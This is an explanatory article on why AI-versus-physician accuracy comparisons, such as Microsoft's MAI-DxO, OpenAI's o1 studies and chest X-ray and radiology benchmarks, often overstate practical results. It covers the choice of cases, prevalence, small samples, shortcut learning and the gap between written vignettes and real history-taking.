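# Why AI-versus-expert comparisons often fail to predict results in practice

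## What a percentage comparison measures

Studies of AI in professional work often report a headline comparison between the scores of an AI system and human professionals on the same task. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use textbooks and internet search, as 박 reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). Researchers have published similar comparisons for reading scans, answering legal questions and writing software. Results in practice are often less impressive. In medicine, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, strong scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with fixed scoring) "have yet to translate reliably to measurable clinical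 outcomes".

Five things fix a number like Microsoft's 83%, and a change in any of them can move it.

- The cases. Rare diseases from a journal and a week of admissions at one hospital will give different scores for the same system and the same doctors.
- The information supplied. A written case contains the facts that its writer thought relevant. A doctor with a patient has to go and get them.
- The comparator, meaning the professionals on the other side and the conditions they worked under. Microsoft's doctors scored 22% without reference sources.
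- The scoring rule. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, had the correct diagnosis somewhere on its list in 78% of 143 published cases and at the top of the list in 52%, Stanford HAI reports. The answers are the same ones.
- Whether the AI acts alone or through a person.

It is easy to overlook whether a score measures standalone performance, meaning the model working alone, or assisted performance, meaning people working with its help. Stanford HAI also reports that, on a set of cases about how to treat patients, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 42%, physicians who could consult it scored 41%, and physicians with only their usual reference sources scored 34%. Neither the standalone score nor the assisted score can substitute for the other. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language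 models and found that clinicians and model together did not always beat the model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which a model's standalone accuracy did not reliably predict how well people did with its help.

### The basic measures of accuracy

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have, and an AI system flags 90 of those 100. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 90/100, or 90%. Of the 900 people without the disease, it clears 810 and wrongly flags the other 90. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, is 810/900, or 90%.

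A doctor who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. Of the system's 180 alarms, 90 were right, so its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, is 50%. Even a system that is 90% sensitive and 90% specific can be wrong in half its alarms, and that share rises as the disease gets rarer.

Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. In this clinic, that is 90 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 90% again. It is the crudest of the four measures. A program that never raised an alarm would also score 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 people are healthy, but it would miss all 100 who are ill. An average can also hide very uneven performance. A system that is right on 95% of 900 routine cases and 45% of 100 difficult ones has an average accuracy of 90%. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call this distributional concealment and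 argue that evaluators should report results separately for each group of users and each setting.

Studies usually report plain accuracy when the answer is one diagnosis out of thousands rather than a yes or no. Microsoft's 83% is an accuracy figure, and readers can't calculate from it how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

### What a few dozen cases can show

Test sets are often small, so luck has a large effect on the score. For example, Stanford HAI describes a test of OpenAI's o1 on 76 real emergency cases. Graders rated its diagnosis exact or very close in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on the stage of the case, and it beat two attending physicians at every stage.

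Take the 67%. A confidence interval is the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For a share *p* of *n* cases, the usual approximation to the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.67 and *n* = 76, this comes to 67% plus or minus 11 points, or roughly 56% to 78%. If researchers kept drawing new sets of 76 cases from the same source and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true rate. With 760 cases the interval would shrink to about 64% to 70%, and halving an interval's width takes four times as many cases.

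The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. The true rate at another hospital may lie well outside it if the patients there are older or the records are worse. The interval also leaves out chance in which doctors were sampled. The 76 cases give a fair idea of how good those two physicians are, but very little idea of how good physicians are in general. Collecting many answers doesn't make up for having few cases. The treatment scores above come from 375 physician responses, all to the same five cases.

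Among 31 studies in the review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 35% had samples that were too small and estimates that were unstable. Most of the studies also asked the model each question only once, so a reader cannot tell how much its answers would vary between attempts.

### From benchmarks to trials

Researchers can test one system in several ways, some much closer to ordinary work than others.

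Benchmarks are the comparisons farthest from practice, because even those that imitate clinical work involve no real patients. They are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and every system gets the same cases, so they are good for comparing one model with another. Some use exam questions, while others simulate parts of the job. MedAgentBench, for example, has AI systems carry out 300 tasks in a virtual patient-record system, and the best model in Stanford HAI's account completed 69.7% of them. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks and describes a shift from testing knowledge to testing practice.

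In a reader study, clinicians interpret a prepared set of images outside normal care. In a simulation, they conduct consultations or make treatment decisions with actors or written cases in place of patients. Researchers can use either design to compare the same kind of clinician with and without the AI. But the clinicians know it is a test, they may have more time than usual, and no one is harmed if they are wrong.

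In silent running, a hospital feeds its current records or scans to the system, but staff do not see the output. Researchers later check the output against what happened to the patients. This tests the system on live data, including missing values, unusual equipment and whichever patients arrive. It does not show how staff would have responded to the alarms.

Researchers need a trial in real care to find that out. A randomized trial assigns people, clinicians or tasks by chance to work with or without the AI, so the groups differ only by luck, apart from the AI. Many trials use a process measure, which records how the work was done. The NOTIFY-1 project, for instance, tested whether doctors prescribed more preventive cholesterol medication after they heard about early signs of heart disease that AI had spotted on routine CT scans. More prescriptions could plausibly lead to fewer heart attacks,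 but counting prescriptions doesn't show whether heart attacks fell.

The closest test is a randomized trial that measures final outcomes, the results the work is meant to produce, such as recovery or survival. Such trials are slow and expensive because deaths and heart attacks are rare enough that researchers must follow many patients for a long time. Some researchers measure an intermediate outcome instead. In a randomized trial of 150 people with diabetes, 71% of participants reached a healthy blood sugar level within a year using a system that builds a computer model of each patient. Blood sugar is a more direct measure of health than a prescription is, but it is still a proxy for the blindness and kidney failure that treatment is meant to prevent.

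This order is approximate. A randomized trial in which doctors answer written cases is closer to a simulation than to work on a hospital ward. A field study, which follows the AI in ordinary use, can measure deaths without randomizing anyone. After hospitals deployed two systems that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sepsis mortality reportedly fell by 17% with one and 18.7% with the other. These are final outcomes in real patients and deserve weight, but without random assignment, other changes in the same period could account for part of the fall.

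### Two meanings of "fails to replicate"

People say that an AI result failed to replicate when either of two quite different things has happened.

Sometimes researchers repeat the same measurement and get a different result. The Epic sepsis model, a widely deployed warning system, had done well in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases in the evaluation that Mondal and Bhardwaj cite, a sensitivity of 33%. Sensitivity was still the measure that mattered, but it was much lower than hospitals had reason to expect. Scores can also drop if a model has seen the test questions in training. Bengio and colleagues note that such a model's score partly reflects memory, so it will fall on new questions of the same difficulty. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote medical multiple-choice questions so that the right option became "none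 of the other answers". The questions called for the same reasoning, but accuracy dropped, for some systems by more than a third.

In other cases, both studies are sound but measure different things. Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. An agent can therefore write working programs at a high rate and still save a team little time.

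Most of the disappointments in radiology, diagnosis, law and coding are of the latter kind, so a headline comparison can be correct and still mislead. Similarly, of the 20 deployment cases that Mondal and Bhardwaj sort by type of failure, 15 involve a convenient measure used in place of the real goal, or a short-term result in place of a lasting one. They picked the cases to support an argument, so the count illustrates the problem but cannot show how common each failure is.

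The remedy depends on whether the score was inflated or measured the wrong thing. If it was inflated, researchers can test the system again on new cases from other places. If it was accurate but measured the wrong thing, a bigger benchmark will only make it more precise, and researchers need to measure what matters instead. Reiter writes in *AI for Healthcare* that benchmarks can filter out really bad systems but cannot identify good ones. This seems right as a rule of thumb, because a system that fails on tidy cases is unlikely to do better on messy ones, while a system that succeeds on tidy cases may still fail on messy ones.

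### How much of the research uses real patients

Most of the evidence comes from studies far removed from clinical practice. Stanford HAI reports that nearly half of clinical AI studies rely on simulated scenarios instead of real patient data. The same chapter cites the January 2026 *State of Clinical AI* report for the finding that nearly half of more than 500 studies used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. Handler, writing about that report, traces the figures to a 2025 review in *JAMA* by Bedi and colleagues. These figures therefore appear to come from a single count, even though several sources report them.

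Reviews of narrower fields give higher shares, though real patients are in the minority in each.

| Review | Studies | Where the test cases came from |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* | 187 | 24% real patient data, 50% none, 26% unclear |
| *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* | 31 | 32% real patient data, 68% invented or curated cases |

The difference from 5% is probably due to field, period and definition. The reviewers could not classify a quarter of the ophthalmology studies because the studies did not describe their data well enough, so the true share could be between 24% and about half. Only a third of the ophthalmology studies compared the AI with ophthalmologists.

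Studies that use real patient data also usually rely on old records. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* reviews 35 studies from 2024 to 2026 on adapting language models to medical decisions. Twenty-two were benchmarks, eight developed models on past patient records, one was a retrospective cohort, and four tested a system prospectively, on cases that arose after the study began.

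Medical imaging is further along. Stanford HAI counts 536 papers reporting prospective trials of imaging AI in 2025, up from 417 the year before and a handful in the early 2010s. Regulatory approval does not guarantee such evidence, however. An analysis of all 1,016 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by December 2024 found that, of the devices with clinical studies, only 2.4% had randomized trial data. Nearly all the devices came to market through a route that does not require a new trial, only that the maker show the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

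The problem extends beyond medicine. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Their reasons include contaminated test questions, narrow tasks, and benchmarks that fail to measure the ability they are named for. One of their medical examples is a study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

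Nobody has studied how most of these systems perform with patients, so none of this is evidence that they do badly. Many of the studies in the *State of Clinical AI* report also tested models that newer ones have since replaced, as Handler acknowledges. A new model can be tested on a benchmark within days of its release, but a randomized trial takes years, so trial evidence will usually be about an older system than the one in the headline.

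## How the choice of cases changes the score

Any diagnostic test works better on some patients than on others, so its score depends on which patients the researchers include. Doctors knew about this "spectrum effect" decades before they had AI systems to test. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a study with too narrow a range of sick and healthy people can make a test look better than it is, both at confirming a disease and at ruling it out. They gave the examples of the carcinoembryonic antigen test for bowel cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Doctors were optimistic about both tests after early studies but later became disillusioned.

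The choice of cases changes the score because many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood sugar reaches 7.0 mmol/L, and every measurement contains some error. A patient whose true level is 12 will test positive even on a poor meter, but one whose true level is 7.1 may well test negative. Most mistakes happen near the threshold, so a test's accuracy depends on how many of the people tested are close to it. In much the same way, a faint shadow on a scan is easier to misjudge than a large tumor.

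Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a pregnancy test would look more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where almost every woman is either clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy. They also simulated a test in two populations, both with a disease prevalence of 20%. When many people were near the boundary between sick and healthy, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 95%. When the two groups were further apart, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

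In about a third of the 23 meta-analyses covered by a review that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, a test's sensitivity or specificity changed with the share of patients who had the disease.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed fixed, the share of alarms that are right would still depend on prevalence, the share of cases in which the condition is present:

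share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The middle row of this table shows the screening clinic described earlier, where half the alarms were correct. The other rows show the same system, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in groups of 1,000 people where the disease is more or less common.

| Prevalence | People who are ill | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
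|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

When researchers test the system on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, nine in ten of its alarms are right. In a screening program where one person in 100 is ill, only one in twelve is right. Both figures are correct, because the share of alarms that are right depends on what proportion of the people tested are ill.

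Both problems often occur together. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection. One report compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopedic clinic, and finds 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Another tests the general population and finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. About 10% of the doctor's patients with symptoms of bacterial infection actually have an infection. The first report's figures imply that 78% of positive results will be right, and the second's imply 50%. So a doctor who adjusted the first report's figures for prevalence would still greatly overestimate how reliable a positive result is.

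### Why researchers choose unusual cases

Researchers have good reason to enrich a test set, which means including a higher share of diseased cases than they would see in ordinary practice. If 1% of scans show a disease, researchers need about 10,000 scans to get 100 diseased ones, and few radiologists will read that many for a study. If diseased cases make up half the set, researchers need only 200 scans to get the same 100.

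Enrichment can make the test easier. Researchers who select sick and healthy people separately tend to pick those whose condition is clear-cut, according to UCSF's course text *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*. Neither group then includes the patients a doctor would have hesitated over.

Other researchers choose cases because they are difficult. If every system scores 97% on an easy set, the results don't show which system is best, whereas scores vary more on a hard set. But a hard set also lowers the score of anyone who struggles with those cases, which can create a large gap between AI and doctors that would hardly exist in daily work.

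Suppose an AI system is right on 80% of hard cases and doctors on 40%. On routine cases, the AI is right 95% of the time and doctors 96%. Hard cases make up 2% of practice. These figures are invented, though the hard-case scores are not far from the 83% and 36% in Microsoft's October 2026 comparison, which included no healthy patients. For 10,000 patients, the results would be as follows.

| | 200 hard cases | 9,800 routine cases | All 10,000 |
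|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses by AI | 160 (80%) | 9,310 (95%) | 9,470 (94.7%) |
| Correct diagnoses by doctors | 80 (40%) | 9,408 (96%) | 9,488 (94.9%) |

The AI's 40-point lead has become a 0.2-point deficit. It correctly diagnoses 80 more of the hard cases than the experts do, but 98 fewer of the routine ones. Its disadvantage on routine cases is only one point, but there are far more of them.

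The result depends on how common hard cases are. With these scores, AI and doctors tie when about 2.4% of cases are hard. In a referral hospital where 10% are hard, the AI would lead by 93.5% to 90.4%. Predicting who does better overall therefore requires knowing the share of hard cases and how both sides do on the easy ones, and a test made up entirely of hard cases provides neither.

### General AI models against radiologists

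Several recent radiology studies have run this kind of test on general AI models, the sort anyone can use through a chatbot. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave 50 difficult scans to five models, four board-certified radiologists and four trainees. Each had to name a single diagnosis from one image, without the patient's history. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%.

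Two months later the same team ran Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports 51% through Google's web interface and an average of 57% over three runs through its programming interface. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the team's second version of the exam, released in 2026 with 200 cases. This version awards points for confident correct answers and deducts them for confident mistakes. The best models came close to the radiologists on plain accuracy but were well behind on points.

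| Test | Cases | Radiologists | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology's Last Exam, September 2025 | 50 | 83% | 30% (GPT-5) |
| The same cases, November 2025 | 50 | 83% | 57% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| Second version, 2026 | 200 | 988.7 of 2,000 points | 758 points (Claude Fable 5) |

Datta and colleagues call their first set "spectrum-biased". They wanted cases that separate novices from experts, so radiologists were bound to do better than trainees. They also left out cases with many plausible diagnoses and cases that need laboratory results to settle. The set is therefore hard in one respect and easier than practice in another, so neither the radiologists' 83% nor GPT-5's 30% measures everyday accuracy.

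Datta and colleagues cite a study of other cases that found the opposite. OpenAI's o1, an older model than GPT-5, scored 59% on the Radiological Society of North America's "Case of the Day" questions, which was not significantly different from expert radiologists' score. Those questions were in exam format, so the choice of cases probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results.

Some case sets are designed to be hard for AI. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) contains 32 real cases, mostly orthopedic. Each case had to have a feature that clinicians expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to overlook or a medical history that conflicts with the scan. Several of the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions were answers that AI systems had given when asked the same question without options. The seven AI systems tested passed 47 of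 224 attempts (21%), and the best passed 8 of 32 cases.

Sharma and colleagues say a surgical trainee should be able to handle this material, but they report no scores for trainees or any other doctors. The 21% also doesn't measure how often these systems fail on ordinary X-rays, because the set excluded them.

A study that calls its cases "hard" should therefore specify whom they are hard for. Two studies can reach opposite results and both be correct. AI won on Microsoft's cases, which came from a journal that publishes puzzles for doctors, but failed on the ClinEdge cases, which came from clinicians looking for cases that an AI would get wrong.

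### How the test setting changes radiologists' scores

Doctors' results in a comparison can change even when the cases stay the same. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms (breast X-rays) that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with mammograms that none of them had read before. The researchers enriched both groups. They then compared each radiologist's decisions about which women to call back for further tests with the decisions that radiologist had originally made in the clinic.

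On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. A reader study may therefore understate how good radiologists are and overstate how much they differ.

Results from nine readers of one type of scan can't establish how large the effect is elsewhere, and its direction may vary. Radiologists who know that a set contains a lot of disease may flag more scans, which would raise their sensitivity and lower their specificity. An AI system with fixed settings processes a scan the same way in a test and in the clinic, so any such effect changes only the radiologists' scores.

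### Chest X-rays from another hospital

In 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues presented CheXNet, an AI model for chest X-rays, and claimed "radiologist-level pneumonia detection" in their paper's title. They had both trained and tested it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the model to see how well it worked elsewhere. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

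They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. None of the test X-rays had been used in training.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
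| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the model trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled X-rays. This is odd because it scored lower on each source separately, with 0.733 on the NIH's X-rays and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's.

About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. Because of this difference in prevalence, knowing where an X-ray came from is a good clue to its label. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, and it scored 0.861.

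The model could easily have used this clue. When the researchers trained a similar network to name the hospital, it was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It picked up on the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, which varies between hospitals. Most other regions of the image also helped identify the hospital.

To test whether models exploit such clues, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. Overall prevalence was always 5%. When prevalence was 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the model scored 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut raised the score on X-rays from the training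 hospitals, which is the kind of score that gets published, but made the model worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed only the suspected cause and the effect followed.

Prevalence also changed how often alarms were right. The researchers set the jointly trained model to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. At that setting, 49% of its alarms were right at Mount Sinai and 1.5% at the NIH.

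Testing a model only at the hospital that will use it does not rule out shortcuts. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency ones every time, partly because the departments used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, 41% against 33%. Testing at many hospitals would still miss some shortcuts. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model could learn to spot the tube, do well at every hospital, and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

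The study found a significant drop in performance in only three of its five comparisons between home and outside data. Models trained on a single hospital's data did not do significantly worse on the Indiana set, but that set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise. Mount Sinai's positive labels also included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so some of the difference in performance may come from labeling rather than from patients or machines.

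A respectable score also doesn't prove that a newer vision-language model can read X-rays if it can answer some questions correctly without them. In a test in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), one such model, Gemma-4-26B, was right on 69% of 71 cases, 11 points below the majority answer of three human readers.

### Data from ordinary clinics

How well Google's system detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, depends heavily on the quality of the photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the system with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening program. All the photographs were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge.

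For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system to grade eye photographs. Previously, a nurse had assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. They report that nurses varied in how well they could judge the images. The new system rejected many of the clinics' photographs as too poor to grade.

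Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, but it leaves the patient without a result. If a system rejects one in five photographs and is right on 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer to 76% of patients. Its accuracy would be 95% in a test that included only gradable images.

The system still worked in Thailand despite these problems. A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, compared it with retina specialists on new patients in the national program. Of the system's positive results, 79.2% were correct, compared with 75.6% of the specialists'. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the specialists' 93.5%. The researchers concluded that it performed similarly to retina specialists, but added that a large program has to take local conditions and workflows into account. This study supports the original claim much better than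 the 2019 test could, because its photographs came from the program as it ran.

Hospital records also differ from place to place, which may be one reason Epic's sepsis alarm did much worse in an outside evaluation than in internal validation. But we can't identify the cause from the drop alone. The outside patients may have been different, staff may have recorded different things at different times, or the two evaluations may have defined sepsis differently. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary one factor while holding the others constant, as in the chest X-ray experiment.

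### When hard cases are the right test

Hard cases are also the ones doctors most need help with. Datta and colleagues defend their choice of cases by arguing that expert judgment matters most in hard cases and that mistakes there do the most harm. This is a fair point, since overall accuracy counts a missed cancer and a misnamed cold as one error each, even though the missed cancer is much worse for the patient.

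In the invented example above, the AI correctly diagnosed 80 more hard cases than the doctors did, but 98 fewer routine ones. If missing a hard diagnosis does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as missing a routine one, the AI's errors do less harm overall, despite its slightly lower total score. Doctors could also handle the routine cases themselves and pass only the hard ones to the AI. Together they would be right 95.7% of the time, more often than either alone.

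But researchers pick out the hard cases for a test set, usually knowing how each one turned out. A doctor meets the patient at the beginning, when a rare disease may look just like a common one. If the doctor consults the AI only when puzzled, some hard cases will never reach it. If the doctor consults it about everyone, most of the patients will have something ordinary or nothing at all, and a test on hard cases alone doesn't measure how often the AI would diagnose a rare disease in them. So the objection justifies testing on hard cases, but not leaving out the rest.

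An enriched or difficult set can still support several useful claims:

- One system does better than another on these cases. Gemini 3.0 Pro's improvement over GPT-5 is a result of this kind, since both faced the same 50 scans.
- A system detects a certain share of disease of the type and severity in the set. This is an estimate of sensitivity, and it carries over to patients with similar disease.
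- A system can solve cases that defeat most doctors, which may be reason enough to try it as a second opinion on patients whom nobody has managed to diagnose.
- Systems share a weakness. On one hip X-ray in ClinEdge all seven missed the same second fracture, so asking another company's model would not have helped.

If researchers report separate scores for hard, routine and healthy cases, a hospital can estimate results in its own practice by weighting each score by how often it sees such patients, as in the tables above. The study has to include enough patients of each kind, with images or records of the quality that the hospital produces. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating a test in the population in which it will be used. Where that is impossible, they ask researchers to describe how severe the disease was among their participants, so that a doctor can judge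 how far the results apply to other patients.

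## What a written case leaves out

Many medical comparisons give the AI and the doctors a vignette, which is a written summary of a patient's case. Before the AI or the doctors see it, other people have questioned and examined the patient, ordered tests, learned the diagnosis and chosen which facts to include.

Suppose a 61-year-old man with chest pain turns out to have an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

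| Stage | What happens | Judgment the test-taker never makes |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | He tells a nurse that his chest has hurt since lunch, and blames the food. | How urgent this is |
| Questions | He calls the pain tight, then sharp, then tearing. He has had a bad back for years, so he mentions his back only when a doctor asks whether the pain has spread. | What to ask, and which answers to trust |
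| Examination | The doctor measures blood pressure in both arms and finds a large difference. | Whether to check the second arm at all |
| Tests | A heart tracing is unclear and a blood test is borderline. The doctor orders a CT scan, which shows the tear. | Which test to order next, and when to stop |
| Writing | An author who knows the diagnosis drops the lunch, the old back trouble and a recent cough. Of the three words for the pain, the author keeps "tearing", the textbook one. | Which facts matter |

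A vignette might read: "A 61-year-old man with high blood pressure has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. His systolic pressure is 170 in the right arm and 130 in the left." Many medical students would recognize the signs of aortic dissection. They would also know there was something to find, whereas many people who come to a hospital with chest pain have nothing seriously wrong.

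*Note2Chat* (2026) draws the same distinction between history taking, which is a process, and the medical note, which is its organized product. Patients may be vague, forgetful or unaware of what is clinically relevant (*MTDiag*, 2026). Exam cases, by contrast, often contain "buzzwords that simplify the diagnostic process", according to the researcher Shreya Johri, quoted by Harvard Catalyst.

### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1

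*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 series, which dates from late 2024, with hundreds of physicians. Five of the six experiments tested o1-preview on written cases, using physicians' scores from earlier studies for comparison.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose published puzzle cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 143 | Correct diagnosis on its list in 78%, at the top in 52% | Lower on the 101 cases with a physician baseline |
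| Explain the reasoning at four points in a virtual patient's case | 20 | Perfect score on 78 of 80 answers | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Decide how to manage a patient | 5 | Median 89% | Median 34% with usual reference sources |
| Diagnose cases that have never been public | 6 | Median 97% | Median 74% with usual reference sources |
| Estimate the chance of disease before and after a test | 5 | Similar to GPT-4 | Much more varied than either model |

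The largest gap was on five treatment cases, each with a series of questions about what to do next. o1-preview scored 89% and the physicians 34%. GPT-4 had scored 42% on the same cases, so most of the gap came from the improvement between one generation of models and the next. After adjustment for differences between cases and between people, o1-preview led the physicians by 48.4 points, with a 95% interval of 38.3 to 58.5. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though five cases cover very little of medicine. The cases also gave everyone the relevant facts and the right questions, both of which a doctor on a ward has to come up with.

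The model's lead on the six unpublished cases was not statistically significant. In the virtual-patient cases, it explained its reasoning far better than the physicians did, but it was not significantly better at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

### Records from a real emergency department

The sixth experiment avoids several weaknesses of vignettes. The researchers randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and used their records without editing them. The o1 model and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses for 76 patients at three stages. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked whether a list came from a person or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

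| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor has seen the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Each figure is the percentage of patients whose list included the exact diagnosis or something very close. (The paper gives 81.6% for o1's best stage, while Stanford HAI's summary gives 83%.) The model's lead was significant at the first two stages. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk from 12 percentage points to 3 (62 patients against 60).

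Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, concluded that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", Smithsonian Magazine reports. The study's design supports that conclusion for the written record. Nobody had chosen these patients because their cases were instructive or removed irrelevant details from their notes. The records were also private, so o1 is very unlikely to have seen them in training.

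But someone had still questioned and examined every patient. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, 79-patient version of the paper, lists what the record contained at each stage. The triage record included the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. The next stage added the emergency doctor's history, physical examination and reasoning, along with test results. By admission, the record contained the admitting team's assessment and plan. At the later stages, o1 and the two physicians could read what the treating doctors already thought, which probably helps explain why the scores rose and converged.

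No one acted on the answers, either. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often care less about the diagnosis than about how urgent the case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next. The sample was small and came from one hospital. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted, so the experiment did not test whether o1 would recognize that someone could safely go home.

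### Making the model ask for the facts

Another way to find out how much a vignette helps is to keep the patient the same and change how the model gets the information. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind, CRAFT-MD. The test used 2,000 written cases, most of them from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model read the whole case in one version and, in the other, interviewed a second AI system that played the patient and answered in everyday language.

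Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, ran a harder version with 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model started with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for seeking care. It then had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and request examinations or tests, but it received only results that the original doctors had recorded. All seven models did significantly worse than when they received the whole case.

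| Test | Model | Whole case | Conversation | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johri and colleagues, four answer options | GPT-4 (2023) | 82.0% | 62.7% | 19.3 |
| Johri and colleagues, no options | GPT-4 (2023) | 48.6% | 26.4% | 22.2 |
| Ravenda and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna (2026) | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 |
| Ravenda and colleagues | GLM 5.3 Flash (2026) | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 |
| Ravenda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 |

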